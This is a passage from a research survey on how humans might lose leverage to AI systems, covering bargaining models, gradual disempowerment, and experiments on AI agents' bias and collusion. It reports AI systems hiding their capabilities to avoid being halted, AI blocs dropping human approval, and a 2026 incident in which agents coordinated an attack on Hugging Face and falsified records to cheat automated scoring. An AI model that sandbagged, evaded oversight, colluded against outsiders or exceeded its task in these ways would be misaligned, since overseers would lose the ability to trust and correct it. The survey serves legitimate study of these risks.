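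Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) is less reassuring. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital. If there are always enough tasks too complex to automate, wages may rise forever. If the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit and automation reaches it, wages collapse, and they may fall earlier if automation outpaces capital. Korinek and Suh also find that scarce resources that nobody can reproduce may make the decline worse.

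The no-AGI zone is the main difference between Restrepo's wage result and Mohseni's pessimism. In bargaining terms, the zone gives humans a disagreement point as good as life before AI, but only if they can keep the land and power it needs. That is easy to assume in a model of competitive markets, where nobody can take what others own, but in 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took large parts of Poland's territory.

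### Would an AI that needs nothing from humans leave them alone?

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI systems legal rights. In the comments, Barnett argues that as humans become less important to the economy, AI systems would find it easier to harm them but would also have less reason to. He compares them to hunter-gatherers, whom few people have a reason to attack today because they rarely stand in the way of anyone's goals. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies might want to oppose them. He also thinks humans would be safer than wild animals are, because humans can negotiate, trade and perhaps enhance their own abilities.

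The analogy covers attacks meant to remove an obstacle but not attacks meant to take something valuable, and hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to people who wanted it. Mohseni agrees that if AI systems could get everything they wanted without touching what humans have, humans would lose nothing when bargaining failed. But AI systems could leave humans much poorer without violence, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

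Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had objected in the same discussion that a peaceful bargain between humans and AI systems could amount to extortion. Both sides may prefer a deal to a war, but the less the AI systems stand to lose from a war, the less they can offer. Eventually they might offer humans a painless death in return for not resisting, and both sides would still do better than by fighting. Barnett replied that this could happen but that humans would probably not end up worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI systems would create so much new wealth. He expected something like a comfortable retirement for humans, though he said he hadn't fully defended this view. More wealth doesn't guarantee that outcome, since in the second example at the start of this section, total output rises from 20 to 100 and humans still end up with 10.

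*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* also predicts that AI systems will cooperate with, avoid or ignore humans, because groups with conflicting goals have often coexisted. That is true, but colonial history suggests that coexistence is less likely when the stronger side wants the weaker side's land.

The better argument for optimism is that sparing humans might take almost no resources. The post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI would kill humans for resources. A commenter replies that sparing them would take so few that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more. Mohseni seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a fully independent AI with insatiable goals would need to be almost perfectly aligned.

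The two views differ mainly over how much humans need compared with what the AI could do with the same resources. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the weight the AI puts on human welfare, and 1 − α the weight it puts on its own goal. Suppose one more unit of resources would add 1,000 to the AI's goal but only 3.7 to human welfare, once humans are back at their old standard of living. An AI that can dictate terms will bring them to that standard only if 3.7α is greater than 1,000(1 − α), so α must be above 0.996. If technology lets humans live as well as before on a millionth of all resources, and a unit is then worth about 370,000 to them, an α of 0.003 is enough. These numbers depend on the units used for the two kinds of value, but the required α falls whenever human needs shrink faster than the AI's use for resources grows.

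Satiable goals help for the same reason. An AI that wants to prove a particular set of theorems, or run a fixed number of factories, gains little from extra resources once it has enough. Mohseni accepts that such an AI might need only moderate alignment to keep humans well off, unless humans also want the power to correct it. The more effective their corrections are, the more the AI has to care about humans to accept them, even if its own goals are modest. Humans who wanted only a comfortable life, like Hanson's retirees, would be easier to satisfy.

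### How much AI systems needed people in 2026

Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI systems still requires people. AI systems depend on people most for physical work, such as building and repairing chip factories, power stations and data centres. Robots can't yet replace the technicians and construction crews. If everyone stopped working, some data centres might run for a while, but not for long after equipment and power lines began to fail. By this measure, AI systems still depended almost entirely on people in 2026, however much office work or research they could do.

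Most people who do this work have little individual leverage, because an AI company can hire another electrician. ASML, a Dutch company, is much harder to replace because it is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Humans could demand a great deal while they controlled the supply chain, but only if they acted together, and most of them don't control any scarce part of it.

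People's leverage could also disappear abruptly. According to Restrepo, automation spreads gradually and wages change smoothly if scarce computing power holds the transition back. If missing algorithms hold it back instead, workers whose tasks are essential may earn a large premium until somebody automates the last of those tasks, and then their wages drop at once. If robots able to maintain power stations and chip factories came last, AI systems might go from depending heavily on people to not depending on them within a short time.

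### Stopping while it is still possible

Humans who foresaw this might halt the development of more independent AI and keep their existing deal. In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, they do so whenever they expect the later deal to be worse. Halting sometimes hurts both sides, because continuing on fair terms would have been better for everyone. If the AI could commit to such terms in the first period, halts that hurt both sides would not happen.

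If there were several AI blocs, humans would also have to halt all of them or accept that any still running would pull ahead. Governments and companies that rely on one bloc would therefore have a strong reason not to halt it first.

Deciding when to halt is hard too, since an AI that expects humans to stop it if it looks too capable has a reason to hide its ability. Mohseni shows that if such AIs are not too common and lose little enough by hiding their ability, every highly capable AI hides it, including the aligned ones. Tests then fail to reveal capability when it matters, and an AI caught hiding its ability is no more likely to be misaligned than one that wasn't. He advises against making a halt depend on capability alone. AI systems' physical dependence on humans should be harder to hide, because inspectors can count the people who work in a chip factory or keep a power station running.

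## Social and economic analysis: how humans could lose influence without conflict

People could lose their leverage because companies, governments and audiences each found it convenient to replace them with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the best-known version of this argument, which doesn't assume that AI systems seek power or that their abilities jump suddenly. Bargaining models don't capture this kind of loss because they treat humans and AI systems as parties that make each other offers, and here people could lose leverage without anyone making them an offer.

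### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures give people much, though far from all, of what they want. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But the systems also can't run without people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter more than the deliberate steering. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society.

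In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms make what people want largely because people have money to spend, which they get mostly by doing work that firms need. If AI systems did that work, most people would lose that income unless somebody redistributed it.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while it overthrows the government. A government with automated weapons and surveillance would have less to fear from disobedient soldiers or protesting crowds.

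Culture depends on people too, because ideas need people to believe and repeat them. A belief that destroyed everyone who held it would die out with them, which has limited how harmful a lasting belief can be. That limit would disappear if AI systems could spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile character called Sydney. Accounts of Sydney spread online and entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

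Employers would have several reasons to replace people with AI. They can copy an AI system for the cost of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes on human labour and must follow safety and wage laws that have few equivalents for AI. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, so employers need the AI even sooner.

### How a loss in one system spreads to the others

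Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people relied on the state to protect them from the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, they would become dependent on the state just as it was coming to need them and their taxes less. If the state also regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they hear. Giving voters more direct power over the state would make the state more vulnerable to AI-made culture, which could shape what voters want.

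Companies can also use their wealth to influence politics and culture, as tobacco companies did for decades. A company that profits from replacing workers has the motive and the money to oppose rules that would slow it down.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) claims that the spiral begins with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. However, its main evidence is that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, and researchers still dispute how large those effects are. The spiral could just as well begin with the economy, since a firm can replace its staff before anyone's values change.

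### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth but lose influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people receive 60. If output grows to 9,000 and people receive 90, their income has risen by half but their share has fallen from 60 per cent to 1 per cent. This is relative disempowerment, and it leaves people in roughly the position of Hanson's retirees. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which by some measures are more productive than ever but have little influence on the states around them.

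The rise in prices that Smith worried about can turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. Suppose people earn 60 units and spend 20 of them on food, housing and energy. If their income rose to 90 but competition from AI companies raised the cost of the same necessities to 100, they could no longer afford them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people if they can still overrule the AI systems, replace them or change the institutions that use them. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain control, and evidence that they are delegating more does not show that this has happened. Kulveit and colleagues argue more convincingly that institutions will want to replace people than that nobody could reverse the process.

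### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario in which several technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind.

The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. Those in materials, construction, property, utilities and robotic manufacturing eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies. One of them develops software that can improve the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

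People get cheap and plentiful goods, which makes the web of companies hard to challenge. Regulators enforcing competition law look for harm to consumers, and these consumers appear to be doing well. The companies stop using human-run banks because they are too slow, so auditors lose the records they relied on. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

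Critch describes several versions of how humans could lose influence through automation. In one, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies. Their economies boom, and stricter countries must follow or lose importance. The outcome is the same each time because competition rewards whoever takes the next step towards automation. Stopping one company or fixing one AI system would change little, because another would take its place. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making individual systems safer.

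The end of this story is harder to believe than the beginning. If a company's AI systems really served its shareholders, it is unclear why they would keep building factories while the shareholders ran out of water. One answer is that boards might tell their automated executives to stop consulting them because consultation is slow. Small losses of control would then add up. If each of 100 steps like this preserved 99 per cent of what the owners wanted, only about 37 per cent would remain. But the owners could correct these errors if they noticed them, and a loyal AI executive would presumably point them out. The final stage therefore seems to require AI systems to be at least somewhat misaligned, whereas the earlier stages require only ordinary competition.

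### Why a stable balance could hasten the process

Suppose three AI blocs each have a strength of 100, and people must approve every important decision. Each bloc grows by 10 per cent a year, but would grow by 15 per cent if it stopped waiting for approval. If two blocs stop waiting, they each have a strength of about 405 after ten years, and the third has about 259. The third bloc's share of total strength has fallen from 33 to 24 per cent and keeps falling.

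The third bloc can protect its position by dropping human approval too. All three are then equally strong again, and the balance is as stable as it was at the start, but people no longer decide anything in any of the blocs.

A single ruling system would not face this pressure, because it could wait for human approval without falling behind rivals. The pressure is therefore a disadvantage of a multipolar order, although a single system might ignore people from the beginning.

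The pressure to drop human approval depends on how much it slows decisions or makes them worse. If dropping it raised annual growth only from 10 to 10.1 per cent, a bloc that kept it would be less than 1 per cent behind after ten years, so keeping it might still be worthwhile. Human review could even help a bloc if it caught expensive mistakes. This seems likely while people understand the decisions they review, but less likely once AI systems are much better than people at making them.

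The blocs could all agree to keep people in charge of certain decisions. Three blocs could reach such an agreement more easily than a hundred, which is a problem for defenders of a multipolar order, because Grace's argument about law is strongest when there are many parties. The agreement would also be hard to verify, because an inspector can confirm that an official signed an order but not that the official understood it or felt free to refuse.

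### Evidence from states that live on oil

Nobody has seen a state that didn't need its people, so Kulveit and colleagues use "rentier states", which get much of their income from oil or other resources, as a comparison. Because these governments tax their citizens less, citizens have less reason to demand a say, and the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the same comparison and expect a government that relied on tax revenue from AI to lose interest in its citizens.

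Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. In 2001 Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries might have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed countries over long periods and found that growing resource income did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect appeared only from about 1980, after many governments had taken control of oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, AI's effect on democracy would depend heavily on whether governments or private companies collected the income from it.

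Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a new source of income that doesn't depend on citizens' work. But Norway still needs its people as workers and taxpayers, so it is only a partial test.

The Gulf monarchies also complicate the argument. In several of them, foreign workers do most of the work but can't vote, and their employers can replace them. Many citizens receive generous benefits and public jobs even though their labour matters less to the economy. As in the bargaining models, being useful is not enough to give workers influence if others can take their place.

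### Why rulers extended the vote

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that states extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. The timing of some reforms fits. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918, at the end of a war that had required mass mobilisation. But French women also did a great deal of war work between 1914 and 1918 and didn't get the vote until 1944.

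Other scholars explain the spread of the vote differently. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote to prevent revolution. Elites could break a promise to help the poor once the unrest had passed, but the vote gave poor people some power to hold them to it. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many members of the elite stood to gain from a wider electorate, because politicians would then compete by offering public services instead of favours to a few. Adam Przeworski's comparison of many countries suggests that unrest helps explain why poorer men gained the vote, but that women often gained it because parties expected to benefit from their support.

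If people won the vote because those in power feared revolt, AI systems that could detect and suppress unrest would be especially dangerous. If competition between parties was the reason, the vote might retain some force as long as politicians had to win elections.

Keeping a right may also be easier than winning it. Many European countries have ended conscription without taking the vote away from anyone, and retired people vote although they no longer work. This is some evidence against the view that people lose their rights as soon as they stop being useful to the state. But these governments still needed most of their citizens in other ways, and AI might remove all such needs at about the same time.

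Rulers who need people don't always give them power. Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on public education, argues that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts in order to teach obedience.

### Could people simply own the machines?

The critique *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that people might stop earning wages but doubts that they would all lose economic power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, companies can make more copies of them until those wages fall, and governments can tax what remains. For example, if AI systems received 80 units of income and people 20, a 50 per cent tax on AI income, distributed to people, would raise their income to 60.

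On this view, the more likely danger is that a few humans end up with nearly all the power. The critique's rough guess is that total human disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but people who own no capital could still lose theirs.

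Owners may also lose influence without losing their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Human shareholders might likewise receive dividends from companies whose decisions they no longer understood. But many shareholders today know little about the companies they own and still receive their dividends, so ignorance alone need not be disastrous.

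Lawmakers can try to keep human owners in place. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company for AI agents and considers the objection that such companies would hasten gradual disempowerment. The paper replies that the returns from automation will have to go somewhere, and that the remedies for some kinds of disempowerment will be political.

### Could voters act in time?

Because the process would be gradual, people might be able to study it as it happened and respond, perhaps with help from AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering only feedback that makes disempowerment worse. He expects people to organise against it, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811–12 and Hollywood writers did in 2023, when their union fought for rules on the use of AI. People whose income depends on AI might organise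 to defend it, which could cause serious social conflict. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

Jedlička is right that people wouldn't remain passive, but their resistance could fail, as the Luddites' resistance to mechanisation did. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if one region resisted AI while others did not, the strongest economies might be those where people had the least influence. The bloc that kept human approval in the numerical example would face the same problem.

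Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. They use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of GDP that a government can raise by taxing labour:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable labour income responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46 per cent of GDP when capital receives 40 per cent of income, but less than 10 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent.

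They propose studying a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and companies bill for. A 10 per cent tax would add $0.10 to each dollar a customer spends on an AI service. Governments would collect it where people use the service, so countries without AI companies would benefit too.

A token tax could pay for public services and support people who lose their jobs. But it would not make the state depend on its citizens' work again, and it might create the AI equivalent of an oil state. Because the tax would apply only to final consumption, the government would still have some interest in people having money to spend. That interest would be weak if most of the money came from the government.

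### Would honest AI systems warn people?

If alignment succeeded, presidents and company directors could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that they would listen, and that the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and companies could agree to stop. It adds that a long period of slightly misaligned AI seems unlikely, because millions of AI systems working on alignment would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

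The same critique also makes the best opposing case it can. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several geopolitical blocs and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. In this scenario, people prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies supply them. Warnings exist, and most people ignore them. Those who want the truth can still get it, but they tend to use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

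An assistant that tries to do what its user wants might withhold bad news from a user who prefers not to hear it. Even an assistant that told voters their government needed drastic reform might refuse to help them force the government to change. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, lists leaving the problem to future aligned AI among the ways people avoid the argument.

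The objection is strongest when a few well-informed leaders control all the AI, since they could coordinate more easily. But those leaders would have little reason to protect everyone else's influence. If control were spread more widely, more people would have a say at first, but they would find it harder to agree to slow down. AI delegates that kept up with fast decisions on people's behalf might help, if people could trust them.

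### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions they make. For culture, they propose measuring how much popular content AI produces and how often people form close relationships with AI. Their political measures include the complexity of laws and the role of AI in courts, policy-making and security forces.

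Common economic statistics could fail to show that people are losing influence. Wages may rise for years before they collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, and GDP may grow fastest while people's influence is disappearing. Employment could also stay high while people mostly approved what AI systems had decided. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If these teams outperform people working alone but their work reflects human values less well, human influence could decline before many jobs disappear.

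*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. People can lose this ability without any AI system gaining it, and one group can lose it while another keeps it. A useful test would therefore identify which people can still change an outcome. Researchers could count how often officials overrule an AI recommendation and how often their decision then takes effect. Governments could also hold drills in which people take over a power grid or a tax office from AI systems for a week. If these takeovers became slower or failed more often over time, people would be losing the ability to regain control.

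Rival AI blocs could keep every treaty and never threaten one another while each removed people from its decisions. War between the blocs would be terrible for humans, but peace would not show that anyone still needed their work or consent. If states did extend the vote partly because they needed soldiers, a secure peace would also remove one of the reasons rulers once had to share power.

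## Experiments and incidents: how AI agents treat one another and people

If AI systems tended to favour one another over people, rival AI blocs could shut humans out without any negotiation. Researchers have looked for this tendency in language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents, by testing whether they prefer text written by AI, asking them to share out points, and putting them in charge of competing firms. In July 2026, hundreds of agents also cooperated in an attack on a real company, though nobody had planned this as an experiment.

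### A preference for text written by AI

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour things that other language models describe. They collected human-written advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba) wrote their own versions. They wrote each advertisement from a bare list of facts that GPT-4 had extracted from the original, so both versions described the same product. The same models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, each time comparing a human-written version with an AI-written one.

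AI-written text might be better, so thirteen research assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written each version. Of the AI-written versions, they judged only those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Author of the AI version | Item | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
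| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for papers and small or absent for films. People also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so quality may explain part of the models' preference for those. Only six human assistants judged each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call this comparison preliminary. They also can't tell whether the models chose against human writing because a human wrote it or because it carried signs of the writer's class or nationality that AI text lacks.

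The effect of a balance of power on humans depends partly on whether each model favours its own text or AI text in general. If each favoured only its own, an AI bloc would treat humans and rival blocs alike as outsiders. If all of them favoured AI text, every bloc would be biased against people who write for themselves.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the original data to separate a model's preference for its own text from a preference for AI text in general. After he allowed for how popular each model's text was with all five models and how often each model chose AI text overall, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. An advantage of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of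 the time.

This is a re-analysis, not a replication with new data, and Żatuchin declares that he runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. Other research he surveys gives mixed results. Several studies find that models give text from their own model family an advantage of about 3 to 12 points when judging it. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* describes work by Jiannan Xu, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, which suggests that a hiring model may favour résumés it wrote over those written by people or competing AI systems. But Żatuchin also cites a study of web content in which Gemini, GPT and Claude, from three rival companies, shared about four-fifths of their preferences.

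People can get around a bias towards AI prose by having an AI write for them, at a cost Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". They also consider a more speculative future in which companies keep the best models to themselves, and AI-run firms gradually come to deal mostly with each other. People could then lose their place in the economy without any conflict or alliance. A model's choice between advertisements is very weak evidence of whether it would help a rival seize the advertiser's property.

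### Sharing points with another group

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted a classic social psychology experiment in which people favour their own group even when a researcher has formed the groups at random. They divided 64 AI agents into two groups. Each agent chose among 13 ways to split points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In one version, the middle option gave both recipients 12 points, and each step away moved one point from one recipient to the other.

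In that version, the agents favoured their own group, and their average choice was close to the option that gave 15 points to their own side and 9 to the other. When Wang and colleagues then told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans, the favouritism disappeared and the average choice returned almost to the equal split. The same thing happened with two other sets of payoffs.

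The agents discriminated against other AI agents over a meaningless label but treated supposed humans fairly, which is the opposite of AI systems uniting against people. Wang and colleagues think the models learned a norm about humans in training, and that this norm restrains a more general habit of favouring their own group.

No humans took part, though, and the points were worth nothing. The fair treatment also depended on the agents believing what the researchers told them. In Laurito's experiments, nobody told the models which text a person had written, and they often put the human version at a disadvantage. A norm of fairness to humans may therefore work only when an AI system recognises that its decision affects a person. With many harmful decisions, that effect wouldn't be obvious. For example, an AI bloc that bid up the price of electricity might never deal with the people who could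 no longer afford it.

### Collusion at the customer's expense

Firms that keep prices high together resemble rival powers that exploit a third party, because they compete with each other but jointly gain at their customers' expense. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms could learn to charge high prices without communicating. Sara Fish and colleagues later found the same with language models that nobody had told to collude. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which summarises that work, the language models avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation.

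An invented example shows why the fear of retaliation is enough. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a month while both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns 15 for one month, and then both earn 6 a month for good because the other responds with low prices. If δ is how much a seller values a month's profit compared with the same profit one month earlier, high prices last when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

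This holds when δ is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. A seller that cares less than that about the future will undercut. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably retaliate, which makes undercutting less risky for the rival.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how well such collusion survives differences between the sellers. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, and set prices over many rounds without knowing the formula that determined demand. Two agents instructed to pursue long-run profit settled on prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10 per cent when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less information about past prices than the other.

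A difference in ability between the sellers had almost no effect. When a larger version of the model competed with a smaller one, prices still rose by 21 per cent, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. The weaker seller got a share of the gains because it could have spoiled the arrangement by cutting its price. Customers, whom the simulation represented only as a formula, could only buy less. If AI blocs behaved similarly, a weak party's safety would depend on its ability to disrupt their arrangement, much as in the bargaining models.

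The agents also raised prices less when there were more sellers. Three language-model agents raised prices by 36 per cent, four by 11 and five by only 3. This fits Grace's argument that plots against the weak become harder as the number of plotters grows, but having five sellers does not reliably keep prices down. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4, which chose how much to produce and invest, kept prices above the competitive level. The leading firms were mainly responsible, because they cut their own output, and the gains were unequal.

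These two experiments mostly matched an AI system with copies or close relatives of itself, so they don't show what rival developers' systems would do. Keppo and colleagues came closest to a contest between different kinds of AI when they paired a language model with a simpler learning algorithm. Prices then stayed within 8 per cent of the competitive level, apparently because the algorithm couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation through its prices. That obstacle might not last, because advanced AI systems from different companies could probably talk to each other.

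Cooperation between current agents also depends heavily on how people set them up, and a few sentences of instruction can encourage or discourage it. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents tended to cooperate in two games, one about sharing network capacity and one about how much firms produce, when the prompts covered several rounds and the game allowed joint gains. The results varied with the prompt and the model. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents without specially tuned prompts priced less steadily and colluded only at the level of the whole market. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion.

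The agents in the pricing experiments were also following their instructions, which were to make money for a firm. High prices made money, so loyalty between AI systems is not needed to explain the result. This makes the experiments more relevant to a world where AI systems serve different owners, because even obedient agents can cooperate at the expense of people none of them represents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

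On 8 July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, and it unintentionally gave many of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the non-profit, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat.

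The agents divided up the work. One issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information. The agents sometimes came into conflict. Still, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined in the attack. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

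About 95 per cent of the agents in this incident were copies of a single model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. A researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. The incident is therefore weak evidence that AI systems take each other's side against people.

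The agents had almost nothing to compete over, either. A method that fooled the scoring would have helped all of them, and one agent's pass did not prevent another from passing. Rival AI blocs that wanted the same power stations, by contrast, could not use what another bloc had taken. The incident therefore provides a lot of evidence about cooperation among copies with a common goal, but very little about cooperation among rivals. The theory that AI systems would ally against humans would have much stronger support if agents from competing companies joined forces against a third party and then had to share what they took.

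Cooperation among copies still matters for a balance of power, because it would allow millions of separate AI systems to act as a single bloc. It also weakens one protection that law might give humans. The earlier estimate of a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 50 recruits would report a plot holds only if the 50 decide independently. If they were copies that always reacted the same way, the chance would be 2 per cent, the same as for a single recruit. Real copies fall between these extremes, as the refusal shows, but a million copies of one model could provide far fewer than a million independent potential informers.

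The agents had no quarrel with Hugging Face and attacked it because it might have information they wanted. Whenever METR saw agents explain why they wanted to falsify records of their own actions, they meant to deceive the automatic scoring, not people. This evidence gives little support to the idea that the agents saw humans as an opposing side, but it does suggest that AI systems can jointly harm outsiders without any hostility towards them.

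METR's account has weaknesses. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and six days on site, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several errors in its work, expect that others remain, and can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also chose the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

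### From present agents to future blocs

Because developers train present models to serve people, it is hard to know whether the models' fair treatment of humans in the points experiment reflects lasting values or a habit that further training would remove. An AI bloc that had abandoned the goal of serving people might stop treating them fairly.

None of these agents had resources of its own. The pricing agents could not keep their profits, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers. Their activity fell sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July. The experiments therefore can't show how AI systems would treat people once the systems no longer needed human-run power stations, which is when the bargaining models predict the greatest danger.

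Companies also train their models on much of the same text. Models from rival developers may rate the same prose highly because they learned from the same websites, and pricing agents were probably trained on textbooks that explain how cartels work. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence that AI systems recognise a common interest. Even so, rival systems that had learned the same ideas about a fair split might agree more easily on how to divide human property.

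The models tested are also old, especially in the experiments on prose. The five that Laurito tested date from 2023 and 2024, and Żatuchin warns that his results don't cover later models.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) has a better experimental design. It adapts two games, *Liar's Bar* and *Cleanup*, so that agents can choose to collude secretly against other players. It identifies collusion by the harm to those players' actual results, without assuming that the agents play rationally.

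A test closer to the question about humans could give agents from three rival developers 30 units of strength each and a fourth player 10, and let any two agents seize what the fourth player has. The fourth player would be a person in some games and an AI in others. If the agents robbed both equally often, weakness would explain the exclusion of humans. If they robbed people more often, that would be evidence that AI systems favor each other over people. The agents would also need to keep what they seized and use it in later rounds, because the danger in a real balance of power comes partly from what a bloc can do with its gains.

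## Tests of AI delegates: whether people can take part through AI systems that act for them

A person who plays against three AI systems will probably be the weakest player. She would do much better if one of the three played for her. AI delegates could similarly give people a place in a balance of power, even if no AI system needed their work or felt kindness towards them.

People would then be members of the order through AI systems, much as citizens are through a government. In 1839 a Belgian farmer had no army or ambassador, but the treaty that guaranteed Belgium covered him because his government had both. Suppose an intent-aligned bloc with a strength of 30 faces two other blocs of the same strength. Its principals (the people it acts for) might have a strength of 1 on their own, but through the bloc they are as strong as anyone else.

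### The strategy-stealing assumption

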